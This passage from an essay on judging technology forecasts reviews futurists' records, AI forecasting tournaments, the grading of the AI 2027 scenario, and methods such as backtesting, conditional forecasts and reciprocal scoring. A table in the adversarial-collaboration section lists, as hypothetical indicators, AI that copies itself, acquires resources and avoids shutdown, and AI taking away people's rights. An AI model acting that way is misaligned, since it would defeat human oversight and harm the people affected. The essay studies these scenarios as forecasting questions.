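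Mullins estimates that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time and concludes that every method did better than guessing. The statistics do not support this for expert opinion, which had a success rate below 21%. Mullins tested only whether each method was worse than guessing, and counted it as better if there was no evidence that it was worse.

Trend analysis did much better, but this may be partly because its subjects were easier to forecast. Half of the quantitative trend forecasts came from one United Nations report on urban and rural population, which changes slowly. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND study of topics such as robots and new weapons.

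The study also found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as those for ten years, but it allowed a larger error for longer forecasts. A forecast made in 1970 for 2000 could be off by nine years and still count as a success, so the similar success rates do not show that distant dates are as easy to predict as near ones.

Vague wording made even some of the forecasts that the researchers kept hard to judge. The RAND study predicted that the military would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The bazooka had existed since 1942, so the researchers assumed that they had misunderstood the forecast. Another forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and Muehlhauser asks how accurate weather forecasts must be to count as reliable.

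Muehlhauser's more serious complaint is that the forecasters rarely gave probabilities. A 37% success rate is poor for someone who was 90% sure each time, but good for someone who was 37% sure. The rate also means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were, and he isn't convinced by Mullins's estimate of how often random guesses would succeed. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts.

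More than one study has found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* examines 100 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data did not explain why. Trends in computing have been unusually steady, which may make it easier to forecast than most technologies.

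### Science fiction writers and futurists

Similar forecasting records can look respectable or dismal depending on who scores them. In 2022, Karnofsky and the blogger Dan Luu published opposite verdicts on people who had predicted future technology.

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he remembered them being called the "Big Three" of science fiction. At his request, the research group Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored the ones it found. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and its last column counts every unclear case as a miss.

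| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, without unclear cases | Correct, with unclear cases as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Arb's scorers rated how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. Of the boldest predictions, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He thinks even casual predictions like these were good enough to justify taking today's more careful forecasts of AI seriously.

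Luu took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions strictly as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. The others on the list had made predictions too vague to score, had made too few that could be judged yet, or had not really made predictions. A business associate of Kurzweil's had credited him with 86% accuracy, citing a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu scored that list and counted 4 correct out of 59.

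Luu objects that Karnofsky's numbers are too generous. Arb accepted predictions that something "may well" happen, which cannot be proved wrong. One prediction it marked correct consisted mostly of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned one based on the author's average. Luu accepts that the three writers would still do much better than the futurists he assessed under a stricter count.

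Luu makes a good case about the wording, but strict scoring also loses information. Kurzweil predicted that telephones would translate speech by the early 2000s. In 2001, he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Both predictions were wrong. But by Luu's own account, phones could translate well enough to help a tourist by 2022, while life expectancy had done nothing like what Kurzweil predicted. Someone who had prepared for translating telephones would have been early, a much smaller mistake than preparing for endless life.

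Neither study shows how often bold forecasts come true. Arb's scorers judged boldness decades later, when they knew the outcomes. Luu did not rate boldness, but he noticed that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be dull, such as that economic growth would not collapse. Kurzweil's overall success rate of 7% is close to the 8.3% action threshold in the running example, but his rate for bold predictions alone was presumably lower.

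Luu also looked for people who had predicted well and found them among insiders with deep technical knowledge. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his 2004 predictions right, and Microsoft executives in the 1990s foresaw much of how the internet would develop. As Luu acknowledges, their success is weak evidence about insiders in general, because he chose them from memory and already thought they had been right.

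### A tournament in 2022

Recent forecasts of AI avoid many of these problems because the forecasters gave probabilities or numbers on questions with clear answers. The largest early set comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the estimates of extinction risk that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The 169 participants were superforecasters and subject specialists.

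Four questions were about how well AI would do on tests. Three of them covered MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to each actual outcome.

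| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An outcome with a 9% chance happens fairly often, so one such result would prove little. The four questions were not independent, because the same advances in language models improved the scores on all of them. If they had been independent, the chance of all four results would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. Even if all four scores always rose together, the chance could be no higher than that of the least likely result, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters much more so.

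The difference could have changed a decision. At the running example's 8.3% threshold, the experts' figure for the Olympiad was just high enough to justify preparing for AI of that kind by 2025, but the superforecasters' figure was too low.

By contrast, forecasts of climate technology were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

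The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. If the tournament had covered only AI, it would have seemed to show that specialists' bolder forecasts deserve more trust.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat either of two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

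### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters. This lets researchers see whether forecasters who have been too cautious correct themselves.

Experts' forecasts seem to have remained too cautious at first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and other models had already solved three between them. This makes the result a noisy measure of progress, but the median expert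 had expected it to take five years.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that included a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives people and AI the same software tasks and finds the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

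Panelists have also come to expect larger effects, though nobody can score these forecasts yet. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the most common view among superforecasters changed from AI being a "technology of the decade" by 2040, like credit cards, to it being a "technology of the century", like electricity. Yet the median expert still did not expect most of the panel to agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists until 2050, assuming this happens before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The panel's definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform nearly all professionals at nearly all their non-physical work.

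In the panel's first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI up to the end of 2030. It asked the experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance the average expert gave it. But someone who thought the rapid scenario slightly more likely than not, and expected everyone to recognise it if it came, could reasonably have answered 100%. Critics pointed out the mistake and the institute corrected its wording, but nobody can work out from the answers what probability the experts would have given.

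### Researchers, company leaders and an open problem

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares how well several groups predicted AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd founded the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that he underestimated it too. The table gives some of his examples.

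| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most of the expert panel | AI assists with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year at the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| AI researchers | AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | 2026 |

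The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when AI could solve problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open mathematical questions with a prize of $1 million each. In September 2026, 28 years before the median forecast, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

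He gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a reasonable way to discount a bold forecast, but the faster trend continued. Second, he misjudged what steady progress looks like on a test. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so small early gains are easy to mistake for a lack of progress.

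Company leaders were the main group to expect too much. Todd says that anyone who assumed their six-month forecasts would come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. He calls the leaders only a little too optimistic, but 18 months is three times the forecast, which can be a large error for a firm deciding when to hire or build. Company leaders also know about unreleased models and have a commercial reason to promise rapid progress, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from good judgement.

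Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and the results fit the short timelines he had argued for. But most of the forecasts are on record with dates and numbers, he includes his own failures, and the institute's results for the tournament and the panel agree with his. He also says his forecast that the leading AI companies would together earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

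### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* was bolder than almost any of these forecasts. It described AI that fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares its predictions for 2025 with what happened.

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast each quantity changed as a percentage of the pace the scenario predicted. The average across the different kinds of prediction was about 65%, which an update in July 2026 raised to about 75%. At 65%, a change that the scenario predicted would take a year takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. The average depends on how one groups the predictions. In February, the average across individual predictions was already 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that was a worse guide.

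The scenario's predictions varied in accuracy. It predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion several months later than predicted, while its revenue of about $20 billion a year was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue had reached about $65 billion a year by September 2026, when the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest company. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their non-numerical predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but prove unreliable in practice.

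Other people who took this view of AI seriously made similar errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey about the kinds of events that would matter if AI began to automate AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the respondents overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025, expecting 88% when it was 81%, and underestimated the AI companies' total revenue by about half.

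Forecasters rarely check their own bold forecasts so openly, and a pace of 65% to 75% is impressive for a scenario that many readers dismissed. But this grade doesn't validate the model behind the scenario, whose faults titotal had pointed out. Progress on METR's measure was 104% as fast as in a typical run of that model but 66% as fast as on the published curve, which contained an error. The grade also doesn't cover the scenario's most important claim, the step from automated coding to superintelligence. Extending the 65% pace would put that step between late 2027 and the middle of 2029, but being right about revenue in 2025 doesn't show that the scenario is right about superintelligence.

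### Real work inside AI companies

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the forecasts look accurate only because people compare them with the wrong thing. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published on how often AI completes the tasks their own staff give it. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

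Estimates from benchmarks are far higher. Todd had used Anthropic's internal index of its models' abilities to estimate that the most powerful models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam mainly compares against lower estimates, which convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, into task lengths on METR's scale. He calculates that these are 33 times too high for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times too high for Google's, and that the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. He also finds that the gap is growing, because task lengths at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

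Part of the gap comes from how people measure the tasks. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and someone who knows the software may be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but points out that the gap is wider than tenfold. Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult, because they consist of tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

An 80% standard can also make AI look weaker on messy work than it is. Suppose that 15% of real tasks fail whatever their length, because the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks. To succeed at 80% overall, the AI must then complete about 94% of the rest, which it may manage only when they are short, even though it could finish many tasks that take hours. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for such failures, so they probably don't explain most of the gap. Staff may also give AI harder tasks as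 it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

The slow growth that Naam reports is more important than the size of the gap, because if the real figure doubled every few months, it would soon close even a 33-fold gap, which is only about five doublings. But the growth data cover only a few months at one company, and Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic.

His findings contradict Todd's less than they seem to. AI improved faster on tests than most people forecast, and it may still be much less reliable at ordinary work than those tests suggest. But the companies' revenue also grew faster than forecast, which would be odd if AI were of little use outside tests.

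### What the AI record can support

People who relied on cautious forecasts of AI's abilities between 2022 and 2026 were usually wrong, even when the forecasts came from superforecasters with good records on other subjects. These forecasters now have a record on AI, so people can correct for their errors, much as someone could with Brier's rain forecasts. A cautious median forecast for next year's test scores should probably be adjusted upward, but the size of the adjustment could change quickly because the forecasters are also learning. Todd says he had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards.

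The errors about mathematics, programming and revenue do not show that bold technology forecasts in general deserve more belief. They all have much the same cause, AI models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one observation than to a dozen. Over roughly the same period, bold forecasts of cheap hydrogen and carbon capture failed. AI forecasts also get this attention partly because AI has moved so fast, and few people go back to score the forecasts for a technology that stalled.

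The record supports relying on measured trends more than it supports boldness. Trend analysis had a good success rate in Mullins's study, and extending the trend was hard to beat in the tournament. In AI the trend was steep, so a forecast that it would continue was bold compared with prevailing opinion, even though it only extended the data. People can still go wrong by choosing or measuring a trend badly. When Kurzweil predicted ever-faster gains in life expectancy, he said it was rising by almost half a year every year. Luu puts the actual figure at 0.3 years for the world and 0.2 for the United States.

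Forecasts of what AI can do also differ from forecasts of how it will affect society. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he reports that they were right. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would become much cheaper, but wrong that homes would therefore have many of them.

A person deciding whether to prepare usually needs to forecast both whether a capability will arrive and whether it will then do damage. Suppose someone raises their estimate of the chance of arrival from 30% to 80% because of the recent record. If the chance of damage after arrival is 10%, the total chance of damage rises from 3% to 8%, just below the 8.3% threshold in the running example. If the chance of damage after arrival is 20%, the total rises from 6% to 16%, and preparing becomes worthwhile. The scores on mathematics and programming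 tests are evidence for the 80%, but they cannot show whether the chance of damage after arrival is 10% or 20%.

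## Whether a forecast can be tested before its date

A forecast about 2060 can't be fully tested until 2060, long after most of the decisions that depend on it have been made, so people look for earlier evidence about the forecast or the method behind it. How much this evidence should count depends on how much more likely it is if the forecast is right than if it is wrong.

Suppose someone gives a forecast a 20% chance of being right. An indicator is 80% likely to appear in the next three years if the forecast is right, and 40% likely if it is wrong. If the indicator appears, the probability rises to

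(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 33%

If the indicator doesn't appear, the same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.52, or 7.7%. An indicator that was 80% likely whether or not the forecast was right would leave the probability at 20%, however impressive it looked. People who promote a forecast usually say what we should expect to see if they are right, but they less often say how likely we would be to see it if they are wrong. Without that second probability, nobody can tell whether a successful early prediction is strong evidence for the forecast.

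### Backtesting

Backtesting means applying a forecasting method to the data available at some past date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Someone who wants to forecast the technology of 2046 could test their method over the same twenty-year span, without waiting twenty years, by giving it only the data up to 2006 and checking its predictions for 2026.

The weakness of backtesting is that whoever designs the method already knows what happened. They can adjust it until it fits, or try several methods and report the best. If each of twenty worthless methods independently has a 10% chance of passing a backtest by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. A fair test fixes the method first and then uses data that played no part in designing it. This is especially hard with language models, which may have read about the events they are supposed to predict.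 Developers can test them on events after their training data ends, but those events usually cover only a short period.

A backtest can expose a bad method, but it can't show that the future will resemble the past. Methods that fit the same past data can give very different forecasts, as titotal's six curves for AI progress do. A backtest is also impossible when the event has never happened.

The closest thing to a backtest of human judgement is checking old forecasts whose dates have passed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, cites work by Philip Tetlock and others on slow-changing matters in world politics. That work found that, on at least some types of question, experts were more accurate than a simple extrapolation from base rates even 25 years ahead, although they were much less accurate than over two years or less. This is mildly encouraging for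 long-range forecasting, but forecasting a technology without precedent is a different task.

### Intermediate predictions

A forecaster can also make predictions that can be checked sooner, as *AI 2027* did for 2025. These test the early part of a forecast directly, but they help us choose between two forecasts only if the forecasts differ about that part, and often they don't. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and AI experts often agreed about the near future of AI while disagreeing about the risk of extinction.

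When two groups' forecasts differ, we may learn much more from one result than from the other. One of the tournament's questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Suppose someone thinks one of these figures is right but has no idea which. If Bostrom affirms it, they should become 90% confident in the experts' figure. If he doesn't, their confidence in that figure should fall only from 50% to 48%.

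Bold and cautious forecasts also fail at different times. A forecast that AI will score at least 90% on some test by 2030 can come true early but can't fail until 2030. A forecast that it will score no more than 33% by then fails as soon as a system scores higher. This makes it easy to collect early failures of cautious forecasts, such as the expert panel's forecast for hard programming problems, before the bold ones can fail.

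A good record on near-term questions is also a limited guide to rare events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the tournaments which identified superforecasters used short-term questions about events that experts gave between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. Nobody had tested whether the same selection and training methods help with rare catastrophes, and Tetlock and colleagues see statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

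Tetlock and colleagues still think near-term forecasts can provide early warnings. They ask what a prudent American president would have done if intelligence briefings in late 2019 had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. In the running example, that change would be enough to make preparing worthwhile. The president would also need to know how accurate the briefers were. In an illustration based roughly on tournament results, superforecasters and ordinary forecasters both catch half of all real events, but superforecasters raise false alarms in 16% of the cases where nothing happens, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Someone who starts with a probability of 20% should therefore raise it to 44% after an alarm from superforecasters, but only to 29% after one from ordinary forecasters.

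### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. People can use these forecasts to say in advance what would change their minds, and others can check whether the forecasts are consistent. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 25% chance, thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring discovery by 2030, and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it came. They must then raise their estimate to 29.7% if the discovery doesn't come, because the two figures, weighted by the chance of each outcome, have to average 25%. Someone who would be reassured by the discovery but no more worried by its absence is being inconsistent.

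Observers can later see whether people changed their minds as they said they would. But until the final outcome is known, they can't tell whether a change of the right size also moved people closer to the truth, since a consistent set of answers can still be wrong.

Conditional forecasts also don't show whether the condition causes the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one in a severe outbreak. The same problem arises with AI regulation, since strict laws may be a sign that something alarming has happened. Karger and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the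 same.

### Reciprocal scoring

When the outcome won't be known in time, organisers can score forecasters against one another. Under reciprocal scoring, they divide people with good forecasting records into two separate teams and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to try hard to find the truth, the best way to match that team's median is to do the same.

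Karger and colleagues show how rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other could fail. Suppose three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If they know that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, and they expect such modelling to lead everyone to the same number, then only the careful answer is stable. The second condition is doubtful for an unprecedented event.

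In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices less than a month ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win prizes only by lottery. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both groups did better than the control group. On a measure that also took account of how uncertain people were, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to make an effort. However, effort helps on questions like these, and the answers came within weeks.

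A second study shows more clearly that skilled forecasters can agree with one another and still share a large error. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. Working separately, they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their forecasts of total deaths, which people could later check, were much too low. The median forecast was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were almost 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021.

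In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring worked for COVID-19 policies but object that it does not solve the problems of reference classes and rare risks. They also doubt that more effort makes forecasts of extinction more accurate. The tournament's medians are now public, so a forecaster who wants to match other people can copy them. These are strong objections to treating agreement as a test of accuracy. Reciprocal scoring may still be useful over shorter periods, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest improvements in forecasts one to five years ahead could save a great many lives.

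### Persuasion and accuracy in the 2022 tournament

The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. It used reciprocal scoring for long-range risks and also rewarded people for explanations that improved others' forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

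They think the participants' failure to converge would be puzzling if people had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. As support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. This pattern fits their explanation but doesn't rule out a simpler one, which is that even careful people won't converge if the arguments they hear are about as likely to come up whichever view is right.

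A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that a complicated argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. That failure is some evidence against the argument, but how much depends on how easily a good argument would have persuaded them. If they rarely change their minds about distant events, the evidence is weak.

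The tournament also let researchers test whether the people who were most accurate about the near future gave higher or lower estimates of long-range risk. On the 38 questions with known answers, the correlations between people's accuracy and their risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So nobody can yet use near-term accuracy to decide which side to trust about 2100. But the test was weak and could have missed a real connection, because the questions covered many subjects and the groups of participants differed little in accuracy. More questions resolve in 2030, including several about AI.

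### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a more intensive study, published in 2024. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and try to settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, were sceptical of existential risk from AI. The other eleven were concerned about it. Most of them were AI safety researchers recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

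They disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. These small changes were only partly due to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

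The participants suggested events that might happen by 2030 and said how each would change their estimates. The table gives the median answers for some of these events. The last column shows the expected effect on the disagreement within the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Expected effect on disagreement |
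|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% | 5.35% smaller |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% | 2.11% smaller |
| The computing needed for top results in a major field of AI falls 100-fold in a month | 2% | 0.30% | 15% | 32% | 1.43% smaller |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% | 0.57% smaller |
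| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% | 1.64% larger |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% | 10.33% larger |

A test by METR or a similar organisation of whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown would be expected to narrow the gap more than anything else on the list, except a quicker version of the same question. In the median pair, the sceptic's estimate is 0.2% and the concerned participant's is 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers find these abilities, the estimates become 0.22% and 30.5%, and the gap widens to about 30 points. If they don't, the estimates become 0.196% and 19.4%, and the gap narrows to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's views into a 22% chance of the finding and put the expected reduction at 1.22 points, or 5.35%. That percentage comes from a logarithmic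 measure; averaging the two gaps, weighted by their probabilities, gives a reduction of about 1 point. By either measure, the expected narrowing comes mainly from the concerned participant, whose estimate would fall if testers didn't find the abilities.

The expected reductions in disagreement are so small partly because of arithmetic. If two people agree on how likely an event is, and neither outcome would reverse which of them is more worried, then the gap between them in percentage points, averaged over the outcomes, can't change. A sceptic who now says 0.1% and updates consistently can't give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. A small expected reduction is therefore compatible with a large change of mind if something surprising happens.

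Some surprising events would barely change the participants' estimates, however. The participants gave AI a 10% to 20% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, and by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open ones. By their own figures, such an event would leave the median sceptic's estimate at 0.12% and the median concerned participant's at 20%. Several other popular topics, including faster economic growth in the United States and compulsory testing of AI systems, would not have changed the median estimate in either group.

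Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may be reasonable, since a change of mind among people they trust suggests that those people have seen new evidence, but the question doesn't specify what that evidence would be.

The groups mostly disagreed about what would happen after 2030. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Observations in 2030 are unlikely to settle that disagreement.

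### Conditional trees

Forecasters might learn more by asking better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about extinction from AI by 2100. They asked each person to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would significantly change that person's estimate, then further events that would matter if the earlier ones happened. The answers form a tree of conditional forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues turned them into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would affect their own views.

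They compared some of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. They measured this by how much people expected to learn from a question's answer, as a share of what they would learn from being told whether AI would cause extinction. The best platform question scored 0.28%, compared with 3.55% for the best interview question for 2030, which was about AI systems taking away people's rights on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year.

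People can choose much better indicators than they usually do, but even good ones leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The raters were also a small, mostly sceptical group, and the scores depend on their predictions about their own future beliefs. The highest score, 6.34%, went to a question about whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and the response would prove ineffective. A government that waited for that evidence would get it too late to prevent those deaths.

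### Whether the evidence is worth waiting for

By Good's theorem, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, but it may not raise it. The indicator in the earlier example is 80% likely if the forecast is right and 40% likely if it is wrong. The table shows the value of seeing this indicator before deciding, assuming that preparing costs 5, averts a loss of 60 and works just as well if done later.

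| Starting probability | If the indicator appears | If it does not | Value of seeing it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 10% | 18% | 3.6% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 33% | 7.7% | 0.2 |
| 30% | 46% | 12.5% | 0 |

Neither the person at 2% nor the person at 30% can cross the 8.3% threshold, so the first won't prepare and the second will, whatever the indicator's result. For the person at 20%, the indicator is worth so little that a slight delay cancels the benefit. If late preparation averts 58 instead of 60, waiting yields 6.9, compared with 7 for preparing now.

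The two groups in the collaboration are in much the same position as the people at 2% and 30%. The finding about copying and shutdown would leave the median concerned participant above 22% and the median sceptic at 1% or below. If the threshold for a decision were 8.3%, neither would decide differently, so neither would have a reason to wait until 2030 for that result.

The same evidence can matter for a cheaper measure. If preparing cost 0.5, the threshold would be 0.83%, and the finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate just above it. That sceptic sees only a 1% chance of the finding, so the prospect of learning it is worth about 0.001 to them in advance. Evidence before the deadline is worth most to undecided people, such as an official who puts the risk at 10% and would prepare at 18% but not at 4%.

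## What false alarms and late responses have cost

In the running example, one missed warning does as much harm as eleven false alarms. Those figures are invented, and in real cases a false alarm could easily do more harm than a missed warning. To find out, we would need to know how often past warnings proved false and how much harm each kind of mistake did.

### Missed warnings

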